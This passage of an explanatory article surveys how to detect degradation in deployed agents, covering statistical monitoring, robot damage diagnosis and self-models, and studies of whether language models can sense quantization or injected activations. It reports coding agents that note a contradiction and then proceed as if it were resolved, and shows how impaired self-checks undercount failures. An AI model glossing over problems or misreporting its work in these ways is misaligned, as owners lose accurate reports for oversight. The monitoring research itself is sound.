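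If *U* has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and there is at most a 2.5% chance that any of the lower bounds is ever wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if monitoring never ends. The method works for any measure of error that has an upper and a lower limit, even when outcomes arrive late or in batches.

The tolerance *ε* keeps harmless changes from causing alarms. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it altered ones and tested whether its error rate had risen by ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate that much, though to a person it looks less serious than blurring them or drawing zigzags over them. A monitor that tested for any change in the images would have raised alarms for all of these alterations.

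When the work keeps changing, this method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline, as on the surgical chart without a reset. Starting a new test at every task solves that problem but weakens the guarantee. With a 5% false-alarm limit for each test, the guaranteed average time before a false alarm is only 20 tasks, so the limit has to be much stricter. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents another version for sudden changes. Its expected delay is shorter for larger increases in errors.

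### Monitoring with few or no known outcomes

Prediction-powered methods combine a few checked outcomes with many predicted ones. Suppose a second model grades all 400 of the agent's tasks in a month and marks 12% as failed. Engineers check 50 of the tasks at random and find that the model underestimated the failure rate on those by eight percentage points, so they raise the overall estimate to 20%. The checks correct the grader's bias, and using all 400 grades reduces the effect of chance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to the problem that Podkopaev and Ramdas studied. Engineers have to keep checking outcomes because the grader may degrade too.

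Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, try to detect drift without using outcomes, by measuring how much each message in a conversation helps to predict the next one. If an agent's harness started losing or misdirecting information, this figure might fall before anyone noticed a failed task. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversations, the figure dropped by 87% to 92%. But they did not test an alarm threshold or measure false-alarm rates or detection delay, and their measure does not show whether an answer is correct. A change in it would be a reason to check some outcomes, but would not prove that the agent has degraded.

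### Warning signs within a single run

Most of these methods need results from finished tasks. A monitor could act sooner if the agent's behavior during a task predicted failure, much as a robot can detect that a movement differs from the expected one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single text to find the point where a language model starts making things up. It estimates that 33 measurements at each token (a word or part of a word) together supply about 3.5 units of evidence, compared with 0.154 for each task result in the example above. In theory, an alarm could therefore follow within a few tokens of that point. The estimate assumes that the measurements are independent, so it is probably too high if they overlap.

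Coding agents sometimes write down a problem and then carry on as if they had solved it. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) tested whether this behavior predicts failure. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others, knowing that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis showed two variables influencing U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed the direction of both influences without asking whether the analysis was faulty, and failed the task. The paper does not count an agent as showing this behavior if it investigates the conflict, argues for one side, or changes its plan to fit both.

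The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read complete records of 44 attempts at command-line tasks by an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and quote any passage that fitted the definition. Of the 16 attempts it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 it did not flag (46%). A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.003). Three of the flagged failures had served as examples in Claude's instructions, but excluding them barely changed the result.

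Pandya and colleagues also got much of this signal with less computation by counting words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" in the agent's reasoning. Of the 16 attempts with the most such words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 that Claude selected. Both methods selected ten of the same attempts, all of which failed. Unlike the word count, Claude quotes the conflict and the action the agent took despite it, so an engineer knows what to check.

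The result was weaker for a second model. Among 43 attempts by an agent built on Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged attempts and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.31). Thirteen of these attempts contained no written reasoning for Claude to judge. Even with Qwen, in the third of the sample with the least reasoning, flagged attempts failed less often than the others. No person checked whether the flagged passages fitted the definition, so Claude may have flagged something else associated with failure, such as long deliberation over hard tasks.

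The warning also comes late. In flagged attempts that failed, the first flagged passage typically appeared after 84% of the run with Qwen, leaving a median of nine steps, and after 83% with Gemma, leaving a median of five. Claude read each record only after the attempt had ended, so the study does not show how well Claude would do with an unfinished record. If it did as well, stopping the agent at the first flagged passage would save little computing time but could keep the agent from submitting faulty work.

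## How robots diagnose damage and adapt to it

Robots are useful for studying how a machine can respond to damage because engineers can break a robot's leg on purpose and measure how well it walks afterwards. Some robots work out what has happened to their bodies and then plan new movements. Others try different movements until one works, without finding out what broke. Spacecraft engineers have described in advance how each part behaves when it works and when it fails, so a program can infer the fault from sensor readings.

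### Models that a robot makes of its own body

In 2006, a team at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to discover the shape of its own body. It had eight motorized joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its program could represent any flat arrangement of eight limbs, but nobody told it which arrangement was right. It worked as follows:

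1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program creates 15 candidate models of the body, each a small simulation, and adjusts them to reproduce the recorded tilts.
3. It searches for a movement for which the candidates predict very different tilts.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program uses the result to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way to walk forward. The robot then tries it.

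Step 3 is needed because many movements provide little information. Suppose some candidates have a short right leg and others have a normal one. If the robot pushes with its left leg, all the candidates may predict the same tilt, so the result cannot show which are wrong. If it pushes with its right leg, the predictions differ and the result counts against one group.

The team compared this method with two versions that used random movements and about the same amount of computing. The program found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs with chosen movements, and in seven or eight with random ones. The robot could not check directly whether its model was accurate, but it could measure how much its candidate models disagreed. Runs with more disagreement tended to end with less accurate models (a correlation of 0.43), so disagreement gave the robot a rough indication of accuracy. The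 team continued with the run whose candidates agreed most, so the rest of the experiment began with one of the best models from 30 attempts.

The robot then lost the lower part of one leg and started the process again from its old model. This time, the program could change only the model's limb sizes. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long. With chosen movements, the program's estimate of that length was off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 cm and 5.6 cm for the random versions. Using the new model, the robot found a different gait and moved forward again.

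In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) gave a robot arm a more detailed self-model. Five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses. A neural network trained on most of these recordings learned to calculate the distance from any point in space to the arm's surface, given its joint angles. Repeating this calculation for many points produces a 3D picture of where the arm should be.

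The program detects damage by comparing this picture with what the cameras record. If the mismatch is much larger than before, it searches for the joint angles that best explain the arm's actual shape and compares them with the angles it commanded. When the researchers unplugged one motor, its joint stayed at 90 degrees. The program inferred an angle of about 90 degrees for that joint regardless of the command, which identified the broken motor. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the motors were working and the arm's shape must have changed.

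The program then needed 50 new recordings and an average of 8.13 minutes of retraining to correct its self-model. A technician can look at the picture to check whether the correction matches the real arm. The program can diagnose only a broken motor or a changed shape, and the researchers left cases with both for future work.

Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, reduced adaptation time to less than a minute by studying possible damage beforehand. Their soft robot wrist contains six plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. A camera inside the wrist tracks how it deforms, and a neural network uses the deformation to calculate the forces on the wrist. If someone cuts or melts a tube, the tube deforms differently and the calculated forces are wrong.

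The team listed 54 ways to damage a tube, by cutting any of 45 links or melting links together in any of nine places. It trained the network on about six hours of measurements from healthy and damaged tubes, then chose 30 representative conditions. After new damage, the LEAP method finds the weighted combination of the network's predictions for those conditions that best fits a short series of known forces. For one tube, this takes 30 seconds of data collection, 5 seconds of preparation and 2 seconds of calculation. LEAP reduced the error by an average of 87% across cuts in different places.

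In another test, a robot arm used the wrist to follow a curved surface by touch. Before the damage, it stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one tube and cut another, it lost the surface before the end, but with LEAP it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path. LEAP's speed depends on having forces to compare with, either from a separate sensor or from a known weight. Repairs also require a new adaptation, since cut tubes were about 9% stiffer or softer after being glued back together.

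### Recovery without a diagnosis

A six-legged robot can walk after losing a leg without knowing which leg is gone, as long as it avoids gaits that rely on that leg. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) use this idea in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*. They object that the Cornell method, which they call Bongard's algorithm after its co-developer Josh Bongard, can waste tests on parts of the body that don't matter for the task. Even with an accurate model, a robot using a gait that works in simulation may slip or fall over on a real floor.

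T-Resilience keeps its simulation of the healthy robot and learns which of the simulation's predictions no longer hold. The program improves a set of 100 gaits over 1,000 rounds of simulation. Every 40 rounds, the robot tries one of these gaits for three seconds, and the program compares the distance the robot covered with the predicted distance. From these 25 tests, the program learns to estimate the mismatch for other gaits, based on when each foot touches the ground. It then favors gaits that are fast in simulation and likely to work equally well on the damaged robot, while keeping the set varied.

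The undamaged robot covered 78 cm in three seconds with a standard gait. With damaged or missing legs, it covered at most 26 cm using the same gait. T-Resilience found gaits that typically covered 30 to 65 cm, depending on the damage. Each search took about 20 minutes, including six minutes of tests on the robot. The researchers' own version of Bongard's algorithm took about 250 minutes and found no working gait in any of the three damage conditions they tried it on. They ran each method only five times per condition.

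T-Resilience had the most difficulty when the robot lost a hind leg. About half of the test gaits tipped the robot over, and the program ignored those tests. Its results were not significantly better than those of a simple local search, which makes small changes to a gait and keeps the improvements. The old simulation of the healthy robot was not a good guide because the damaged robot's stability was too different.

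The old simulation did help to detect misleading measurements. The robot used a camera to estimate how far it had gone, and local search sometimes found gaits that made this system greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the measured distance differed too much from the predicted one. Koos and colleagues describe the self-model as a "credibility check" on the sensors.

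In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues did most of the search for gaits before any damage occurred. Each gait has 36 settings, too many to explore on a damaged robot, so they sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground. Using five values from 0 to 100% for each leg gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 types of gait.

A computer filled this map by starting with random gaits, then repeatedly copying a stored gait, changing it slightly and simulating the result. It kept each new gait that was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks, the map contained about 13,000 gaits and a predicted speed for each.

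When the robot's performance drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, and the program uses the result to correct the predictions for similar gaits. After one test, of gait *a*, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for gait *x* is

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *a*) × (*m*(*a*) − *P*(*a*))

Here *P* is the speed on the map, *m* is the measured speed, and *k* measures how similar two gaits are, from 1 for identical gaits to close to 0 for very different ones.

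Suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for gait *a*, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. For a similar gait with *k* = 0.8 and a mapped speed of 0.28, the prediction falls to 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.12. For a very different gait with *k* = 0.1 and a mapped speed of 0.25, it falls only to 0.23, so the robot should try that gait next. One failure can thus rule out many similar gaits. The program also tracks the uncertainty of each prediction and somewhat favors gaits it has little information about.

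The robot stops searching when it finds a gait that reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. For example, it stops if the new gait reaches 0.22 meters per second and no prediction exceeds 0.24. The speeds below are medians of 40 runs, in meters per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
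| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Recovery from the four kinds of damage took a median of eight tests and 66 seconds. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, and it usually found a new way to reach a bin within 30 seconds. The walking robot needed the map, because a similar search through the 36 settings without the map found no working gait.

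### Speed and information about the fault

The methods differ in how much preparation they need and in what they tell a repair crew.

| Method | Preparation | Work after the damage | What a person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell self-model | Define the possible body shapes and learn the healthy one | 16 test movements and about 300,000 simulations | Estimated size of each limb |
| Visual self-model | Record thousands of poses | 50 recordings and 8 minutes of retraining | Which motor failed, or how the shape changed |
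| LEAP | Measure healthy and damaged tubes | 37 seconds for one tube | That the tube's response changed |
| T-Resilience | Build a simulation of the healthy robot | 25 tests in about 20 minutes | Which gaits no longer match the simulation |
| Map of gaits | Run simulations for two weeks | 8 tests in about one minute | Which types of gait still work |

The times are not directly comparable because the robots and tasks differed. For example, LEAP restored a sense of force, while the gait map restored walking. The fastest methods also required the most preparation, which helps only if the damaged robot still resembles a case covered in advance.

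A repair crew can sometimes infer the fault from the behaviors that still work. When the robot in the gait experiment lost a middle leg, some of the gaits that used that leg least still worked well. An engineer could infer from this roughly where the damage was, but not whether the leg was missing, jammed or without power. A technician needs to know this to choose a spare part, though a robot far from help may be able to keep going without knowing it. Koos and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having a robot build a new self-model if it fails to recover with the old one.

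### An engineer's model of a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA tested a program called the Remote Agent on its Deep Space 1 probe. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts. A planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids, into a schedule of tasks. An executive turned those tasks into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone inferred the spacecraft's state from the commands and sensor readings.

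Engineers gave Livingstone a model of the spacecraft's parts. The model listed the states each part could be in, including faulty ones, and the readings to expect in each state. After every command, Livingstone predicted the new readings. If the actual readings differed, it looked for combinations of states that would explain them all and chose the most likely one. It could therefore infer the state of a part that had no sensor of its own.

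Suppose the executive commands the camera to turn on. The switch sensor still reads "off", but another sensor shows that the camera is drawing power. Either the switch sensor is broken, or the switch has failed and the power sensor is also wrong. If each fault independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the one-fault explanation is about 1,000 times as likely as the two-fault one. If both sensors had indicated the camera was off, a failed switch would have been more likely than two broken sensors.

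The executive then requested a way to restore what the current task required. Livingstone used the same model to find the lowest-cost working state the spacecraft could reach from the faulty one, and returned the first action needed to get there. The action could be repeating a command, resetting a device or switching to a backup. Livingstone checked the result of each action before recommending another. The task could continue if the schedule had enough spare time.

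If no repair worked, the executive discarded the rest of the plan and put the spacecraft on standby. The planner then made a new plan for the goals that were still possible without the broken part. This could be slow, as plans in the experiment took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. Unlike a robot in a team, Deep Space 1 had no partner to take over its tasks.

The flight test, which used simulated faults, began on May 17 with plans prepared on the ground and was designed to move to onboard planning as the team gained confidence. SpaceDaily reported at the time that a software bug stopped the experiment on May 18, after it had met about 70% of its objectives. The team met the remaining objectives by May 21, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) and the later technical report. In the last simulated fault, a thruster would not turn on. SpaceDaily reported that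 the Remote Agent detected the problem and switched to another set of thrusters.

Livingstone's model described parts of the spacecraft, such as the camera and the power switches, but not the Remote Agent's own code, so Livingstone could not diagnose the bug that stopped the experiment. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults. Simulated faults are a limited test of diagnosis because the people who choose them usually know which faults the model can represent.

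### Robots that report their competence

After a robot finds a fault, its supervisor still needs to know whether it will finish its task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that robots estimate this from information their planning software already produces. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), has five factors.

| Factor | What it assesses |
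|---|---|
| Task interpretation | Whether the robot has understood what the user wants |
| Model quality | Whether its predictions match what happens |
| Solver quality | How its plans compare with those of a trusted planner |
| Expected outcome | Whether its plan is likely to meet the user's standard |
| Past experience | How it performed on similar tasks |

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for calculating only two of these factors, solver quality and expected outcome. For solver quality, a program learns to predict how well a slow but trusted planner would do and compares that with how well the robot's own plan does. For expected outcome, the robot simulates the task many times and compares how far the good results exceed the user's standard with how far the bad ones fall short of it.

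Suppose the user wants a delivery within 60 seconds. In ten simulated runs, the robot takes 50 seconds eight times and 90 seconds twice. The faster runs beat the limit by a total of 80 seconds and the slower ones miss it by a total of 60, a ratio of 1.33. A formula converts this ratio into a confidence score. The robot meets the limit in 80% of runs, but the score also depends on how far each run falls from the limit. It is therefore not a probability of success, and checking its calibration as if it were would be a mistake.

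Such scores can still help people make decisions. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes a study in which 255 paid online participants supervised a simulated delivery truck and decided whether to send it out on each of 40 tasks. Participants who saw one or both of the scores earned more points than those who saw neither, and took about the same time to decide. The scores also slightly increased their trust in the truck.

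A score calculated before the task can go out of date if the robot or its surroundings change. Repeating all the simulations every second would take a lot of computation, so in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the robot reassesses itself only when something unexpected happens. It saves its predictions from the initial simulations and compares them with its observations during the task. For each observation, it calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all results less likely than the one it observed.

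Suppose the robot expects to have traveled 4 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, but has traveled only 3. Under a normal distribution, there is about a 4.6% chance of a result further from the prediction than this, so the index is 0.046. A lower index means a more surprising result. If the robot tracks several measurements, it uses the lowest index. When the index falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs new simulations and updates its confidence.

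In the 2023 experiment, a simulated robot chose between three delivery points on a map with craters and dust. Reassessment made no difference when the obstacles stayed in place, but when they moved during the task, robots that reassessed themselves completed significantly more of their 100 deliveries than robots that relied on their initial assessment. Reassessment also raised the robot's confidence when obstacles disappeared, and a supervisor could respond by giving the robot more independence.

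In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) then measured how this index responds to different problems. In simulation, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included an area that slowed the robot down, 0.16 when the model left out that area, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path. The robot slowed down in the first case too, but its model had predicted this. The index is higher when the model's predictions are more accurate, so a robot whose model predicts failure can have a high index.

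The average of 0.88 also suggests that the model allowed for too much variation. If its stated uncertainty had been accurate, the index for each measurement would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest of several would have averaged 0.5 or less. Predictions this broad prevent false alarms but make small declines harder to notice.

Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment with ten simulations took 46 seconds. Raising the threshold made the robot reassess itself more often, which reduced the error in its confidence but increased computing time. The owner has to balance the two when setting the threshold, much like balancing delay against false alarms when monitoring a record of results.

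### What carries over to language-model agents

The Cornell robot's way of choosing tests would also work for a language-model agent. Suppose the online shop's engineers suspect that either the outdated note or a faulty model update caused the agent's payment mistakes. Another payment task with the same note would reveal little, because both explanations predict failure. Correcting the note on a copy of the agent would reveal more, because the explanations then predict different results. The copy should recover if the note was the problem and keep failing if the update was.

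An owner could also prepare something like the map of gaits for an agent, which might list its success rates with an older model, an empty memory or a different set of tools. If performance dropped, the owner could try the most promising alternatives without knowing the cause. However, the gait search works because similar gaits tend to fail together, and it is not obvious how to measure how similar two versions of an agent are.

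Language-model agents also get feedback more slowly than robots. A robot can measure its speed in a few seconds of walking, while one task shows only whether the agent passed or failed. If each alternative needed about 33 tasks, as CUSUM did in the earlier example, testing eight would take more than 250 tasks. However, the owner can run many copies of the agent at once, which is impossible with a single damaged robot.

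Livingstone's method suits the harness better than the language model. An engineer can list the main ways a search tool might fail and test for each one without judging the agent's reasoning. No comparable list of healthy and faulty states exists for a language model's billions of weights.

The robots also had cameras and motion sensors that recorded what their bodies actually did. A credibility check like the one in T-Resilience is much weaker for a language-model agent that uses the same model to predict its results and to judge them.

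Even with good sensors, a robot cannot diagnose a fault that its self-model cannot represent. After its damage, the Cornell robot could consider only changes in limb size, so it could not have correctly diagnosed a jammed motor. The shop's outdated note causes a similar problem. The tests pass, as the agent expects, so a monitor that checks only for unexpected results would not detect the problem.

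## Whether a language model can tell that it is impaired

A robot with a broken leg can detect that it has moved a shorter distance than predicted. A language model has no sensors that measure its own calculations, and it may still write fluent text when those calculations go wrong. To test whether a model can tell that it is impaired, researchers need an impairment they can switch on and describe exactly, such as quantization.

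### Quantization as a known impairment

Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, and often calculating with fewer bits too. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. To convert a 16-bit model to 4 bits, a program typically divides the weights into groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels on that scale. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory, but the rounding errors can make its answers worse.

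The online shop's agent could get worse overnight if its provider switched to a 4-bit quantized version of its model to save money, and the agent's context would contain no record of the switch. Researchers can recreate this situation by giving the original and quantized models the same prompts.

How much ability a model loses to rounding depends on both the number of bits and the rounding method. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) measured the loss on two standard tests. On average, 4-bit versions lost more than 8-bit versions. The AWQ method cut the scores of one Gemma model by around 20%, while GPTQ generally did less harm.

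### Self-reports and internal traces

Izawa and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, storing each model's weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used 240 variants of the questions to ask each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights used. Even the 16-bit models made mistakes, so they looked for changes in the answers as precision fell. They found no meaningful change at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed, and the results varied widely between rounding methods. The researchers attribute the changes to the damage itself, since a badly degraded model may answer any question differently.

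Showing the models text that they had just written did not consistently help. To see whether the text contained any evidence of the writer's precision, the researchers had the 16-bit model read answers written at all three precisions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the writer's precision from the reader's internal states, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. A second probe worked on the internal states of the three versions themselves while they processed identical questions.

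The researchers also trained models to do these tasks. For the task based on internal states, they attached the same small set of extra weights to all three versions and trained those weights to produce the right number of bits.

| Evidence | Judge | Accuracy (guessing gives 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Probe | Below 40% |
| One text | Trained model | About 38% |
| Three texts to compare | Trained model | About 60% |
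| Internal states | Probe | Nearly 100% in early layers |
| Own internal states | Trained model, familiar rounding method | 100% |

With three texts to compare, the trained models picked out the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time but confused the other two. An agent working alone sees only its own output, so it would need a sample from an unimpaired copy to make this comparison.

The perfect score in the last row did not carry over to other rounding methods. When Izawa and colleagues applied the extra weights to 8-bit models made with unfamiliar methods, the models always answered "16-bit". Changing only the size of the groups of weights sharply reduced accuracy, and training on two methods did not solve the problem. The training also made 16-bit models more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized. The models had learned labels for particular patterns of rounding errors, which would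 not help an agent recognize a fault that was not in its training.

The study leaves room for better results. Its models are small by current standards, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning.

### A model built to report its precision

In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) added parts to two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, so that the models could report the numerical precision they were running at. They used nine formats, from 32-bit down to 2-bit numbers. The unmodified Qwen3 identified its format in 11.5% of 1,224 trials, about the same as chance (11.1%). It always chose one of two high-precision formats, regardless of which format it was running in.

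The added parts work in three steps:

1. **A special token.** A model looks up each token in a table that holds a row of numbers for it. Dai and Fan filled the row of an unused token with values that each format rounds differently. On a grid with three steps between 0 and 1, for example, the value 1/3 stays the same, but on a grid with four steps it moves to 1/4. The pattern of rounding errors across the row works like a barcode. The chat software puts this token near the start of every conversation.
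2. **An attention head.** This type of component carries information from one position in the text to another. The added head takes its input almost entirely from the special token and writes one of nine codes into the model's internal state at every later position.
3. **New neurons.** In each of the 24 layers that follow, 256 new neurons help to turn the code into an answer. They are the only part that Dai and Fan trained. In half of the examples in the final stage, they paired a model in one format with the code for another and trained the neurons to name the format in the code. This kept the neurons from relying on other traces of rounding.

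Some formats store identical weights and differ only in how the processor calculates with them. The special token also helps with these formats, because the calculations change the code too. The original weights did not change, and the models' scores on a mathematics test did not change significantly.

Dai and Fan checked that the answers came from the added parts by removing the code in one test and replacing the special token with an unused one in another. They had lost the first set of trained neurons, so they trained a second set, which answered all 216 questions in these tests correctly when nothing was removed.

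| Condition | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| With the added parts | 99.9% correct | 98.9% correct |
| Code removed | 33% | 27% |
| Special token replaced | 10% | 22% |

Finally, when the code of a different format was swapped in, the models named that false format in 86% to 87% of trials, except when running at 2 bits. This is good evidence that the code causes the answers.

The reports are reliable only under the conditions that Dai and Fan prepared for. Many downloadable models mix several formats, and the modified models misidentified most of these mixes. Of two Qwen3 models with separately trained neurons, one identified a popular 4-bit mix as a 16-bit format and the other identified it as a 4-bit format. On three other backends (the software and hardware that do the calculations), accuracy fell to between 44% and 78%. Training on codes from two backends raised accuracy to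 100% on one and 97% on the other, so each new backend needs its own calibration.

Even a correct report of lower precision does not include how much it harms the model's performance. A shop agent that reports 2-bit weights has no estimate of how many more payment changes it will get wrong. Dai and Fan leave this estimate to later work. It cannot be derived from the format alone, since the same rounding can harm one model much more than another.

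### Research on introspection

Other researchers have looked for self-monitoring in models without such additions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

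Lindsey had told the model in the prompt that concepts might be injected, but an agent with a real fault would get no warning. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

A model's denial is weak evidence that it has no information about a disturbance. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of an injection in the internal states of a Qwen model that denied there had been one. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

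Random noise resembles a hardware fault more closely than an injected concept does. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight models on one sentence at a time, either by setting random values to zero (dropout) or by adding random amounts (Gaussian noise). Given two sentences, every model could identify the disturbed one with about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%.

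With only one sentence, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of undisturbed cases. At the highest strengths tested, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 96% of the time. The disturbances did not similarly lead them to answer yes to unrelated questions. Only two models got better at naming the type of disturbance as it grew stronger.

These models may do better than the quantized ones because the noise affected only one sentence, leaving the rest of the prompt unaffected for comparison, whereas quantization changes the calculations from the first token on. This explanation is a guess, since Fornasiere and colleagues leave quantization to future work.

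### Simpler explanations

A model might appear to detect a disturbance because the disturbance makes it more likely to answer yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to detect some injections with 97% accuracy, but the same injections also made it more inclined, by almost exactly the same amount, to answer yes when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude and found no such bias, so the objection does not apply to every model.

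A bias toward yes also cannot explain how the Llama model found which of ten sentences contained an injection, with up to 88% accuracy. But a model may be able to locate a disturbance without having general access to its own workings. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed that a probe could find the disturbed sentence among nine in 37% of trials even in a network with random, untrained weights, compared with about 11% by guessing.

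Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models react to anything unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its internal states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

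A general alarm could be useful to an owner even if it does not count as introspection. But a strange customer request might set it off, and the alarm would not help engineers decide whether to repair the model, the memory or a tool. It could also miss a fault present from the start of a session, because nothing in the session would look unusual by comparison.

### One cause for bad work and bad judgment

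The fault that spoils an agent's work may also spoil its judgment of that work, as the shop's outdated note did. This is the common-cause problem. With Lindsey's strongest injections, the concept dominated the model's output, but the model did not report it and sometimes wrote garbled text. With 2-bit weights, the unmodified Qwen3 in Dai and Fan's study could not give an intelligible answer about its precision.

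Suppose the shop's agent checks its work, reports the failures it finds, and never reports a success as a failure.

| Per 100 tasks | Healthy agent | Damaged work, intact check | Damaged work and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures reported | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Reported failures | 8 | 24 | 9 |
| Unreported failures | 2 | 6 | 21 |

If the impairment also degrades the agent's check on its own work, the owner sees reported failures rise from 8 to 9 while actual failures triple. Collecting more of the agent's reports will not correct the undercount, because they omit the failures the agent misses. An agent's predictions of whether it will succeed at a task have the same weakness.

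Even the 16-bit models that Izawa and colleagues tested could not reliably report their precision, so quantization had no working self-monitor to damage, and the results are not a clear example of this problem. A monitor can also survive severe damage to the rest of the model. The modified Qwen3 named its format correctly in at least 99.6% of trials at every precision, including 2 bits, because Dai and Fan had designed and trained the added parts for all nine formats.

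Such protection covers only the faults its designers anticipated. The changes that made Claude Code worse were in its harness and settings, so the ability to detect changes in numerical precision would not have revealed them.

### The comparison with anosognosia

Izawa and colleagues named their study after the neurological condition anosognosia. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term in 1914 for patients who seemed unaware that one side of their body was paralyzed, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, explain that such patients may insist they can raise the paralyzed arm or climb stairs, even after they have tried and failed. Estimates of how common anosognosia is after right-brain damage range from 15% to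 54%, depending on how it is assessed.

Paralysis alone does not cause this unawareness. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 95 unaware and 79 aware patients, all with severe paralysis of the left arm after a stroke. Unawareness was associated with damage to three networks, which the researchers link to monitoring movement, updating beliefs about oneself and noticing important events. No single network explained it fully. A stroke that paralyzes an arm and also damages these networks is a common cause, in the sense described above, of the paralysis and the unawareness.

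The comparison fails in one respect, because the patients could monitor their movements until the stroke, whereas Izawa and colleagues think language models probably never developed the circuits to monitor their precision. Blood pressure might be a closer comparison, since even healthy people cannot feel it and have to measure it with a cuff.

Recovery of awareness also differs between patients and models. Pacella and colleagues cite earlier findings that about 32% of patients are unaware of their impairment very soon after damage to the right side of the brain, but only 5% are six months later. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that some patients became more aware after watching videos of themselves, which clearly show that an arm is not moving. Rereading its own text would help a quantized model less, because the text contains almost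 no trace of the model's precision.

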